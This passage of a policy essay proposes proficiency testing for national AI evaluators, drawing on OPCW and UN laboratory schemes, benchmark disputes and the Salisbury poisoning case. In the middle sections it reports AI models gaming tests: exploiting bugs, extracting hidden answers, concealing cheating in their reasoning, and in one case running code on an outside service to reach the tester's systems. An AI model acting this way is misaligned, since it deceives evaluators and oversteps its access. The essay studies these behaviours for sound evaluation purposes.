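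The choice of harness can even reverse a ranking. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC Prize's list, Fable 5.2 is slightly behind Astra with 97.72%, and both models' figures are presumably from adapted harnesses.

Changing the harness also distorts comparisons over time. The same list shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, a rise of 92 points. If both models had been tested with the standard harness, the rise would have been about 55 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for basing its GPT-6 announcement on the higher figure.

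Both harnesses are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted one to see how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. The adapted result will usually matter more for uplift findings, since an attacker has no reason to handicap the model. A government could still prefer the standard result when deciding which of several models to examine first, but it should know which harness produced the result it has.

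Smaller differences in set-up can also affect scores. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a short instruction from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answers to maths problems. Without that instruction, scores were 5–10% lower.

A less obvious source of disagreement is that testers can mean different things by "safeguards off." For its capability tests, CAISI had the American models' outer safeguards disabled, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but left in place the refusals that companies had trained into the models. A second tester who also removed those refusals could get a higher score, although both would say they had tested with safeguards off. CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

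### Eight months behind, or two?

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI's results for Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro show where the difference comes from. DeepSeek's report did not include the first three benchmarks in the table.

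| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, non-public set) | 63% | 46% |
| Average of the six other benchmarks | 87% | 88% |

DeepSeek's model was 14 to 17 points behind on the first three benchmarks, but on the other six, which cover science, maths and software, CAISI's figures support DeepSeek's claim that the two models are about equal. The choice of tasks therefore explains most of the disagreement.

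The other explanations fit less well. CAISI combined the results into one score per model, with 95% margins: 999 ± 27 for Opus 4.6 and 800 ± 28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The difference gives an En number of about 5, far too large to be chance. To rule out a faulty set-up, CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Weak elicitation may have contributed. CAISI says its scores on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent and limits on computing. But these affected the American models too. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also 17 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, which apparently did not use the agent.

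CAISI's method of combining results also matters. It treats AI models like students and tasks like exam questions, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This works well if one kind of ability explains success at everything. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 at maths but lagged at hacking, so any single figure for its ability depends on the mix of tasks. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subject areas and to each benchmark within an area. For these nine benchmarks alone, that rule would give half of the weight to the three on which the model lagged. If all nine counted equally, those three would have a third of the weight, and the lag would probably be shorter.

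It is less clear why the model did so much worse on those three. It may have seen some of the public questions in training, which would have raised its scores on the other benchmarks. The maths tests were too easy to separate these models, since both scored above 90% on all three. Or the model may really be weaker at hacking and abstract puzzles. CAISI's eight-month figure would be a fair summary of the model's ability only under that last explanation, while DeepSeek's two-month figure would be misleading under any of them. CAISI found a similar pattern in July, when Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding but CAISI's PortBench put it well below even Opus 4.6.

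Chinese officials might suspect CAISI of choosing tests that favour American models. In the headline of an earlier release, from 2025, CAISI said DeepSeek's models had "Shortcomings and Risks". CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it had the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This rules out picking the tests afterwards to suit a conclusion, but CAISI could still have known from experience which kinds of task Chinese models do badly on.

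A third country could check most of this. The hacking puzzles are public, and ARC-AGI-2 comes from ARC Prize, which is not a government body. PortBench would be the hardest part to check, because CAISI built it and keeps it private.

Anyone who compares such results has to check which version of the model was tested. ARC Prize lists "DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813" at 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, about 15 points above CAISI's figure, but that version was released in August, later than the one CAISI tested. CAISI also averages the results differently from ARC Prize, so the two figures don't show that either organisation made a mistake.

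### When the best tester fails

Errors in elicitation mostly make a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is, whereas a chemist can err in either direction, by losing some of a substance or by contaminating the sample with more. Poor prompts, missing tools and tight limits all lower a model's score, as would the model holding back when it recognises a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro remarked in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional.

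Grading against the consensus can therefore punish the wrong tester. Suppose four testers score a model at 47, 48, 46 and 64, and the organiser allows a spread of 5. The median is 47.5, so the fourth tester's z-score is:

z = (64 − 47.5) / 5 = 3.3

A z-score beyond 3 in either direction counts as a failure, so the fourth tester fails with its result of 64. The other three pass, with z-scores within 0.3 of zero. But if the fourth tester had better prompts, 64 is the right answer. With 64 as the assigned value, the other three have z-scores between −3.2 and −3.6, and all of them fail.

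The highest valid score is usually the best guide to what a model can do. It will be slightly too high, since the best of several results is partly due to luck. With four equally good testers and a run-to-run standard deviation of 3, the highest of four single runs would be about 3 points above the true value on average, which is small compared with a gap of 16 points.

It is difficult to establish that a score is valid, because scores can be too high as well as too low. The model may have seen the questions in training, the grader may have been lenient, or the model may have cheated. METR (2026) found an extreme case of cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model often exploited bugs in the test or broke its rules. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

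METR reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. When METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. When it counted cheating as success, the result was more than 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. All three figures came from the same attempts by the same model, so two testers' results could differ by a factor of 24 solely because they scored cheating differently.

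METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Taking the highest score would have been a serious mistake in this case.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried it at least some of the time. When the institute asked the models about it afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. The institute therefore has another AI model search the records for cheating, and its staff read transcripts before it publishes a result.

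Cheating is especially hard to grade in tests of hacking. During one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems. A model that steals the answer from the test's server has failed the puzzle but has shown a skill that a government worried about cyber attacks would want to know about. It makes sense to report such cheating separately and leave it out of the score.

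A protocol swap alone can't show that a high score is valid. If the questions have leaked into the model's training data, every team that uses the fourth tester's protocol may get 64 too. The examiner should also have the fourth tester run new questions of the same kind, because a score that depends on leaked answers will fall. The other testers should grade the fourth tester's transcripts to check for leniency and cheating. If the score holds up, the examiner should probably accept it, however far it is from the median.

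### Secret knowledge and national bias

Some testers, such as the staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, know things they can't tell the others. The American taskforce TRAINS had not even said which benchmarks it would use when *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* described its plans in 2026.

An examiner could test for the effect of classified knowledge by sending the same transcripts to a weapons laboratory and an ordinary tester. If the two testers agree on general physics but differ on weapons design, classified knowledge is the likely cause of the difference. But the laboratory may not be able to share its marks for individual answers, since marking a weapons answer as correct would confirm it to anyone who saw the mark. It might have to give only a total, which would make the comparison much less useful.

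Outsiders may be unable to tell secret knowledge from national bias. In November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese AI models with a classified annex. The public part warns that these models can behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" and recommends building an American alternative. Another government can't tell whether the annex contains strong evidence for the warning or commercial rivalry influenced the warning.

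Bias is easier to detect when testers from rival countries test models from both. In this invented example, each figure is a tester's average score for several models:

| Tester | American models | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Chinese | 66 | 61 | 5 |

Each team scored its own country's models higher than the other team did, and the gaps differ by 10 points. If the American team were just better at elicitation, it would probably have got higher scores for both groups of models. The pattern is what bias would produce, but the figures don't show which team is biased.

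Familiarity could produce the same pattern. Testers probably know more about models from their own country and may get advice from the companies that make them. If the gap closes when each team uses the other's protocol for the foreign models, the cause was probably elicitation. If it closes when graders see the transcripts without the models' names, the cause was probably biased grading. Names are fairly easy to remove from transcripts but hard to hide from a team that works with the model itself, because a model's answers often reveal who made it.

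### Disagreements about acceptable risk

Governments may accept the same measurement and still disagree about what to do. GLM-5.3 is a good example. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), its maker, Z.ai, warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Z.ai then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for this kind of security work.

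The American figure for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and Japan's corrected figure were both close to Z.ai's own, so a better measurement would not have settled this dispute. The remaining disagreement was over whether two weeks gave defenders enough time to prepare, and whether free access would help defenders more than attackers. Evidence can inform both questions, but retesting the model provides little of it. How much risk to accept in return for the benefits is a political choice.

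Asking each government what it would do if the other's score were right can show whether they disagree about the measurement or about the threshold for restricting a model. Suppose two testers score a model at 62 and 47, and both governments restrict models that score above 60. Each government would change its decision if it accepted the other's score, so the dispute is about measurement. If the scores were instead 62 and 64, but the governments' thresholds were 60 and 75, neither would change its decision, and no proficiency test could resolve the dispute.

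Governments have a reason to blur this distinction. A minister who wants to keep a useful model on the market may find it easier to question a foreign tester's methods than to admit to accepting the risk. The distinction is much harder to blur if the government published its threshold before seeing the score.

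## What rules would a scheme for qualifying national AI testers need?

A government that has published a threshold for weapons uplift must still decide whose measurements to use. AI evaluators can already show their competence in several ways, but none currently requires them to find an answer that an examiner knows.

### How AI evaluators qualify now

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip the outside test if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint an appropriately qualified evaluator.

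Both exemptions are awkward. The first depends partly on benchmark scores, so a faulty harness that makes a dangerous model look weak could also exempt it from outside testing. The second lets a company go without an evaluator when good ones are scarce. The code has no proficiency test to establish who is qualified.

A national accreditation body could assess an AI tester's staff, records and procedures under ISO/IEC 17025. No proficiency test exists for weapons uplift, so for now the tester could check its results some other way. If someone set up a suitable test, the existing accreditation rules would probably require accredited testers to include it in their plans.

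Evaluators have also written guidance for each other. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators, among other things, to avoid benchmarks that are too easy or too hard. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends explaining an evaluation's purpose and the contexts its results apply to. An evaluator could follow all this advice and still get a wrong answer, and neither document includes a proficiency test that would catch the error.

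The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says its member companies use outside assessments to confirm their own results, add independence or bring in expertise. A company that hires an assessor has to judge for itself whether the assessor is competent.

### A list of laboratories without a pass mark

The United Nations has a similar problem with biological weapons, because the treaty that bans them has no equivalent of the OPCW. The only international way to investigate an alleged attack is therefore a mechanism under the UN Secretary-General. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs looks after this mechanism and keeps a list of laboratories that might analyse samples, according to its *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*.

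Any member state can put a laboratory on the list. The state describes the laboratory's staff, safety level, accreditation and experience with proficiency tests, but UNODA's *Information to be provided by Member States* sets no minimum for accreditation or test results. The list had 97 laboratories in December 2025 and 102 in July 2026, when UNODA (2026) was still checking and mapping what they could do.

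States had been nominating laboratories for decades before anyone tested them systematically. Appelt, Rohleder and colleagues (2021) write in *Strengthening the United Nations Secretary-General's Mechanism to an alleged use of bioweapons* that little information was available before 2017 for choosing the most suitable laboratory. Germany started RefBio that year, a series of exercises run by its public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute. RefBio now offers one exercise a year each on bacteria, viruses and toxins. Denmark, Sweden and China have organised other exercises, and France plans one for February 2027.

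These exercises have found weaknesses. In the 2024–2025 exercise on plague, 30 laboratories from 19 countries took part and most identified the bacterium correctly. But 5 of the 19 laboratories that tried to identify the exact strain in living samples got it wrong, according to Spiez Laboratory's *UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop Report* (2025). Identifying the strain can help show whether an outbreak was natural and where the bacteria came from.

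A poor result has few consequences. Under the United Nations' 1989 procedures, expert consultants use the results to assess each laboratory but may reveal the assessment only to the Secretary-General. A state that suspects an error can ask for a summary of the conclusions about its own laboratory. The paragraphs on laboratories contain no pass mark or procedure for removing a laboratory from the list. A weak laboratory is less likely to be chosen for a mission and can join the training that RefBio offers after its exercises.

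A laboratory can also avoid a poor result by skipping an exercise. Since 2018, 35 laboratories have taken part in at least one of RefBio's virus exercises, but only nine have taken part in all six. Spiez Laboratory's *UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop Report* (2024) records that consultants and laboratories met in May 2023 to discuss how to judge the results, what to do about laboratories that did not take part, and whether to reassess laboratories before a mission. The OPCW had settled most of these questions before it named its first laboratory.

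The UN relied on the OPCW's laboratories for its 2013 mission to Syria, according to Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute on both the UN's and the OPCW's lists. That was a natural choice for a chemical case. In *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use*, Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues (2025) count only three missions in the mechanism's history, all about chemical weapons, so its biological laboratories have never had to defend a finding in a real case.

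RefBio seems to be a good way to improve laboratories, but it is a poor model for recognition because a foreign government can't find out how any particular laboratory performed.

### Who sets the test, and who may take it

The cheapest option is to let states volunteer to run exercises, as the UN does. This brings in organisers from rival countries, but it makes the scheme depend on their budgets. UNODA warned in its 2026 newsletter for the listed laboratories, *The Secretary-General's Mechanism*, that its partners' financial difficulties had made funding for the year less predictable. Separate organisers also set different tasks and mark them differently, so their results don't form a single record.

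The testers could also take turns running the rounds, as OPCW laboratories do. The OPCW has about thirty laboratories, so it can easily spare two to prepare samples and evaluate reports. The International Network has ten members, and some of them probably do little weapons testing. If eight took part and two of them ran the round, a quarter of the participants would go ungraded. The British and American institutes have the most experience, so they would often be asked to run rounds and might seldom be tested themselves.

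AI companies are probably best at building reference models, but they would then be examining the people who judge their products. A small permanent office would avoid most of these conflicts of interest. It could buy models from several suppliers, keep the answers secret and send coded reports to volunteers for grading. It would need steady funding and a few people good enough to work at a leading AI company, who may be harder to find than the funding.

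The scheme could admit any tester or only those nominated by a state. RefBio admits laboratories that no state has nominated, and an AI scheme would have even more reason to, because there are so few national testers. Private evaluators could take the same test, and a state that wanted to give one of them official standing could nominate it later.

A proficiency test can work even with one participant if an examiner knows the right answer and fixes the acceptable error beforehand. Ten or fifteen participants would be too few if their own average supplied the right answer. In New York State's test for trace metals, for example, the Wadsworth Center (2026) calculates target values with robust statistics only where the data permit, and it takes the acceptable error for lead and cadmium from US regulations.

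With only a few testers, it is hard to tell how difficult a round was. If three out of four miss the same model, the model may have been unreasonably hard, or the three may not be very good. The examiner could ask outside researchers to try the models beforehand. It could also reuse a few unpublished models in later rounds, though each reuse increases the chance of a leak.

### Approval for one kind of work at a time

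The OPCW approves laboratories separately for environmental and biomedical samples, and a laboratory can hold either approval or both; OPCW (2024) sets out the biomedical scheme. RefBio's results show why separate approvals are sensible, since a single approval for "virus analysis" would have hidden a difference in how well laboratories performed two tasks. In its 2024–2025 exercise on filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola, laboratories named the right species in 97.3% of cases. In a training exercise on the same family, their success at describing signs of genetic engineering fell to 57% for one set of data.

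AI testing probably has similar gaps. Testers who can get a model to write attack code may have nobody who can tell whether a virus protocol would work. Others who run excellent question sets may never have recruited people for a trial. If the scheme approved testers separately for four kinds of work (question sets, elicitation, human trials and tests of safeguards) in each of four fields (biology, chemistry, nuclear and cyber), it would have sixteen approvals, some with only two or three candidates.

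A cheaper arrangement would have one general exam in elicitation and statistics, which involve much the same skills in every field, and a shorter exam in each field on choosing tasks and judging answers. The required standard could depend on the tester's role. *Evaluation of Laboratories Supporting Invasive Bacterial Vaccine-Preventable Disease (IB-VPD) Surveillance* describes an African meningitis-diagnosis network in which the pass mark was 75% for most local and national laboratories but 90% for regional reference laboratories. A tester whose findings other states will act on could face a higher pass mark than one that advises only its own government.

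Field exams raise the problem of dangerous content. Biologists deal with it partly by making the material safe. RefBio, for example, sends out some samples of killed bacteria. Engineered viruses would be hard to include in a physical exercise, so organisers have used genetic sequences as data files, which also avoids export rules and shipping costs. An AI examiner could similarly hide a harmless skill in a model, using the same kind of lock as for a dangerous one, and send this version to every tester. Testers with the right clearances could then take a second version with real weapons content, in groups of states that already share such secrets.

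The safe version may not be equally difficult, however. In the plague exercise, 14 of 19 laboratories (74%) identified the strain in living samples, but the success rate for killed samples was only 53–60%, perhaps because laboratories couldn't grow more of the bacteria. An AI examiner would need several testers to take both versions before treating a pass on the safe version as evidence about the other.

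For nuclear weapons, the second version might have to stay within one country. The examiner would then have to trust that country's report of its own tester's grade, which is much weaker evidence than a grade given by someone outside the country.

### How much should a miss cost?

The OPCW fails a laboratory for one false positive, and this rule often decides who passes. In its first trial test for toxins, which ended in March 2025, 27 laboratories looked for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison. Twenty-two got an A, one got a B, and the other four reported false positives.

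An AI examiner might want the opposite emphasis, because a missed danger can do more harm than a false alarm. This choice of emphasis can decide which testers qualify. Suppose the examiner sends out 20 models, ten of which have a dangerous ability. One tester, East, finds seven of the dangerous models and raises no false alarms. Another, West, finds nine but also reports danger in four of the harmless models.

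| Grading rule | East (3 misses, 0 false alarms) | West (1 miss, 4 false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Fail for any false alarm or more than 3 misses | Pass | Fail |
| 1 point per error of either kind, fail above 4 | 3 points, pass | 5 points, fail |
| 3 points per miss, 1 per false alarm, fail above 8 | 9 points, fail | 7 points, pass |

The limits in the last two rows are equally strict in one sense, since each is 20% of the points a tester would get for being wrong about every model. The testers swap places only because the examiner has changed the number of points added for a miss. East scores better when a miss adds fewer points than two false alarms, and West scores better when it adds more.

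There are good reasons to penalize misses heavily, since a wrong finding of no uplift is harder to notice than a wrong warning, and harder to undo if the model is open-weight. But a false alarm may keep a useful medical model off the market, and ministers will stop listening to a tester that raises too many.

The right price also depends on how common dangerous models are. Half of the models in this test were dangerous, but suppose the true figure for new models is 10%. If East and West each tested 100 new models and made errors at the same rates as before, the results would be:

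| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models found | 7 | 9 |
| Dangerous models missed | 3 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 36 |

A government that chooses West avoids two misses but accepts 36 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm. In the test, the threshold was two, one-ninth as high. An examiner who deducts three points for a miss is therefore implying that a miss is 27 times as bad in real use. That may be too low for a model that helps people spread a lethal virus, and is probably too high for one that helps them break into badly protected websites.

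A very high penalty for misses would let a tester pass without running any of the models. With four points per miss and the same 20% limit, testers would fail above 10 points, and someone who reported danger in all 20 models would get exactly 10. The simplest protection is to set separate limits, for example no more than two misses and no more than four false alarms. The examiner would also have to decide how to score "inconclusive", because if that answer carried no penalty, a tester could avoid every error by never reaching a conclusion.

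Separate limits let a scheme qualify a tester for only one kind of finding. All seven of East's warnings in the second table are correct, while only 9 of West's 45 are. West is a little better at clearing models, since 1 of the 55 it clears is dangerous (about 2%), compared with 3 of East's 93 (about 3%). A government could reasonably act on a warning from East at once but ask for a second opinion on one from West. If the scheme published both error rates, each government could decide how much weight to give each kind of error instead of accepting the examiner's weighting.

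### Two testers with the same blind spot

Using two testers may help more than adjusting the penalties. If two testers like East examined a model independently, and a government acted when either found danger, both would miss only 9% of dangerous models (0.3 × 0.3) and they would still raise no false alarms. West misses slightly more and raises far more false alarms. The UN's investigation procedures include a version of this. The team prepares three sets of samples and has two laboratories analyse theirs at once. The third laboratory normally starts only if the first two results are inconclusive or contradictory.

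The calculation fails if the two testers tend to miss the same models. In the worst case, both miss the same 30%, and the second tester adds nothing. Shared tools make this more likely. The International Network's guidance points evaluators to Inspect and Moonshot, two programs that come with many public benchmarks.

Biologists face the same danger. Appelt and colleagues warn that even high-quality genetic sequences can produce false results when a laboratory compares them with an unchecked reference database. A RefBio working group of twelve institutions is now compiling a set of reliable reference genomes. This should remove many errors, but every laboratory that adopts the set will share any that remain.

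The scheme should not ban shared tools, because most small testers would do worse with their own software. A known-answer test can show how often testers who share tools make the same mistakes. Suppose two testers each miss 9 of the 30 dangerous models in three rounds. If their misses were unrelated, they would have about 2.7 in common on average. If they had eight or nine in common, a government should count their agreement as little more than one opinion. The scheme could publish these overlaps for each pair of testers. It could also include models that the most popular tools are known to get wrong, to see which testers catch the errors.

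### How often, and for how long?

OPCW laboratories usually take one test a year, so a record of three tests goes back at least two years. That is acceptable in chemistry, but AI testers might have replaced most of their methods in that time. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay by the AI governance non-profit Fathom, points out that a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. A tester's grade can similarly go out of date, for instance if the tester earned it on chat models and then has to test agents.

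More frequent rounds would help. With three a year, the last three grades would cover only eight months, but the examiner would need 60 new models a year if each round used 20. That seems possible, since Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models for one study, although those models had planted habits rather than weapons knowledge.

The testers' workload may be the tighter limit. The blue team in the UK AISI contest spent 240 person-hours on five models and got three wrong. At that rate, a round of 20 models would take 960 hours, or about half a year of one person's time, and three rounds would take a year and a half. UK AISI could spare this time more easily than an institute with a handful of staff. Smaller testers might enter only one field, or take one round a year and have their approval marked with the date.

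The scheme could make better use of each round by combining results across rounds. Suppose a good tester misses 10% of dangerous models, a weak one misses 30%, and each round includes ten dangerous models.

| Rule for misses over three rounds | Good tester passes | Weak tester passes |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 2 in every round | 80% | 6% |
| No more than 5 of 30 in total | 93% | 8% |

The first rule resembles the OPCW's, because one bad round disqualifies a tester. It would reject one good tester in five. The second rejects far fewer good testers and accepts only slightly more weak ones, so an AI scheme should probably prefer it. The examiner could still look separately at the latest round, in case a tester that used to be good has lost its best people.

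The examiner also has to keep changing the test, or testers will learn to pass it without getting better at their jobs. Practice is useful if it makes them better at drawing out hidden abilities in general, but harmful if it only teaches them to recognise the examiner's usual way of hiding those abilities. RefBio's participants knew which agent to look for until 2025, but from 2026 they don't. RefBio has also made modern genome sequencing compulsory in its bacterial and viral exercises, so a laboratory can't keep passing with old methods.

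A disguised test, like those at the Houston laboratory, would be even harder to train for. An AI company could send a tester one of the examiner's models as if it were a new product awaiting release. At least one senior person at the tester should know that such tests occur, so that the tester doesn't issue a public warning about a product that doesn't exist.

### Names, suspension and the way back

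Many proficiency tests keep the participants' names secret, which encourages weak laboratories to take part and admit their mistakes. The Wadsworth Center gives each laboratory a confidential three-digit code. *Benefits of a European Project on Diagnostics of Highly Pathogenic Agents* describes a project in which each laboratory could compare its scores with those of the other participants but could not tell which laboratory had received which scores.

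Identifying testers only by code would defeat the purpose here, because a government can't decide whether to recognise a British finding if it doesn't know which grade was British. Codes wouldn't hide much anyway, since with four testers in a field, people who work together regularly could probably guess which tester wrote each report from its style. The better compromise is to run one or two trial rounds under code and then publish every later grade by name.

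Besides embarrassing testers, publishing their error rates could help a company with a risky model choose the tester that misses the most, though everyone could at least see from the published record that it had done so. The scheme should publish error rates by field but withhold which tricks fooled which tester, since those details would also help anyone trying to hide a model's abilities.

Suspension should be automatic when a tester exceeds a limit, because a vote among governments would invite bargaining. A tester with too many misses could lose its standing only for findings of no uplift and keep it for warnings of uplift, which others can check more easily. A tester that skips rounds should also lose its standing. Otherwise, the easiest way to avoid a bad grade would be to skip the round, as it is on the UN's list.

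A suspended tester could return once its latest three rounds were within the limits. In the meantime, it could examine new models alongside a qualified tester, which would give it practice and give governments a second look at each model. New laboratories in India's measles network similarly had to test samples in parallel and agree on at least 90% of results before they could report on their own, according to *Expansion of the measles and rubella laboratory network, India*. Parallel testing should not replace the known-answer test, because the two testers might agree on a wrong answer.

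The scheme also needs a rule for findings that a tester made before it failed a round. Suppose a tester passes in January, clears six models and then misses half of the dangerous models in the May round. Its methods may have been failing for months, and other governments may have let all six models onto their markets. The tester should have to tell every government that relied on those findings, and a qualified tester should repeat the tests, starting with any open-weight model that its maker has not yet released.

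## Would governments accept the findings of a tester that had passed?

The OPCW has run proficiency tests since 1996, long enough to show how governments treat findings from laboratories that passed. Two cases are especially informative because the evidence pointed to Russia, an OPCW member with good laboratories of its own. Both involved Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists reportedly developed.

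### Salisbury, 2018

On March 4, 2018, a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain's laboratory at Porton Down identified the agent as a Novichok. The British government blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to check the identification.

OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) reports that its team checked the three patients' identity documents, took their blood and collected samples from places that were probably contaminated. The team also asked for portions of the samples that British officials had taken, so that OPCW laboratories could check Porton Down's results. Two designated laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others analysed the blood. All four found the agent, as Britain's representative told the OPCW's Executive Council (Wilson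 (2018), in *OPCW Executive Council meeting*). The summary, dated April 12, confirmed Britain's identification and noted that the chemical was very pure. Only the classified full report, which went to every member state at Britain's request, named the chemical.

Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Moscow had confidential information from the Swiss laboratory at Spiez, according to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*. He said that Spiez had found BZ, a drug that temporarily disables people, and a chemical used to make it. He added that BZ had been in American and British arsenals. He also argued that the victims' symptoms fitted BZ better and asked why the OPCW had left BZ out of its report, according to TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted*.

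The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied on April 18. According to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), which includes his closing remarks, the precursor came from a control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory prepared. Two designated laboratories had found and reported it, as they were supposed to, so they had in effect passed a small proficiency test during a real case. Lavrov had presented their correct answer as evidence of a cover-up.

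That explained the precursor but not BZ itself. Wilson said that none of the four laboratories had detected BZ in any sample from Salisbury. Switzerland's representative said that a Spiez report would not have used the language that Lavrov claimed to quote (Olivieri Lozano, 2018, *Statement by Nadine Olivieri Lozano*). Russia's foreign ministry was still sceptical, saying the explanation did not fit its own analysis of the OPCW's report, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog’s Spy Poisoning Probe*.

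The OPCW's account is much more plausible than Lavrov's, partly because it explains why two laboratories would have reported such an unexpected chemical. But the public had to take Üzümcü's word for it, since he revealed what was in the control sample only after Lavrov had spoken. Lavrov had said the report did not mention BZ. Üzümcü said the full report already reflected the finding, which only member states could check.

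An examiner can avoid this problem with little effort. Before sending out a control, the examiner writes down its contents, adds some random text and publishes a digital fingerprint of the document. In a dispute, the examiner releases the document and anyone can check that the fingerprint matches. The random text stops people from guessing the contents by computing the fingerprints of likely chemicals. An AI examiner who mixes reference models with real ones could do the same with the answer key.

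### What the laboratories settled

The laboratories largely settled what the chemical was. Even Lavrov accepted that the samples contained A-234, a Novichok, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). The dispute was mostly about questions that a proficiency test does not cover.

Russia questioned how the chemical had got into the samples. Its ambassador to the United Nations said it was strange that one victim's blood still contained the intact agent 18 days after exposure, and suggested that someone had injected it shortly before the OPCW took the sample (Nebenzia (2018), in *Letter dated 19 April 2018 from the Permanent Representative*). The OPCW's experts told the Council that the agent was stable, so its survival was not surprising. But the OPCW's own record of the samples began more than two weeks after the poisoning. Its laboratories could establish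 what was in the blood when the team took it, but not everything that had happened before.

AI testers could face a similar accusation, because a hostile tester could train a harmless model on dangerous material and then announce that it gives weapons uplift. If the model is open-weight, a third tester can download the original files and repeat the test, but if it is closed, outsiders may have only the company's word about which version the tester used.

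Russia and Britain also disagreed about who had made the agent. Nebenzia said that any suitably equipped laboratory could have produced it. Wilson agreed that neither Porton Down's analysis nor the OPCW's identified the country or laboratory of origin. He said the agent's purity suggested a highly sophisticated laboratory, but Britain's case against Russia depended mainly on other evidence. This included intelligence that Russia had made Novichoks and tested ways of delivering nerve agents, such as putting them on door handles, and that it had a motive to attack Skripal. Other governments could not easily check this intelligence.

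Confidentiality made the dispute worse. The OPCW does not give member states the laboratories' full reports, because these could reveal which laboratories did the work. Russia's representative complained that the Secretariat had given the analytical data only to London (Shulgin 2018, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*), but Wilson said every state had received the same report as Britain. According to Olivieri Lozano, confidentiality exists to keep the analysis impartial. But it also left Spiez unable to defend itself. The laboratory's spokesman said its contract barred him from commenting (TASS, *Swiss Spiez Laboratory 'bound to OPCW for confidentiality', says spokesperson*).

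More openness would probably not have satisfied Russia. Shulgin said Russia would accept no conclusion until its experts had access to the victims, the OPCW's analytical data and all of Britain's information. Nebenzia also wanted Russian experts to take part directly in the investigation. According to Wilson, the Russian embassy in London had made their participation a condition before April 4, more than a week before the OPCW published its results. A better test record for the laboratories could not have met that condition. Russia had also approved the OPCW's investigative procedures in advance, as Arms Control Law points out, but still challenged them.

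The response of other governments is more encouraging. Many of Britain's allies expelled Russian diplomats in March, before the OPCW had published anything, so they evidently did not need its laboratories' findings. Switzerland waited until the OPCW had reported, then accepted that the agent was a Novichok and said Russia had legitimate questions to answer. It withheld judgement on who was responsible until the British police had finished their investigation.

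This is one case, but governments might well respond to AI findings in a similar way. If British testers reported that an American model gave weapons uplift, close allies might act on the finding and the American government might reject it, whatever the testers' grades. The grades would matter most to governments that had not yet taken a side.

### The Navalny samples

Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition politician, fell ill in Russia on August 20, 2020. Doctors treated him first in Omsk and later at a hospital in Berlin. A German laboratory identified a Novichok, and laboratories in France and Sweden agreed, according to the Arms Control Association.

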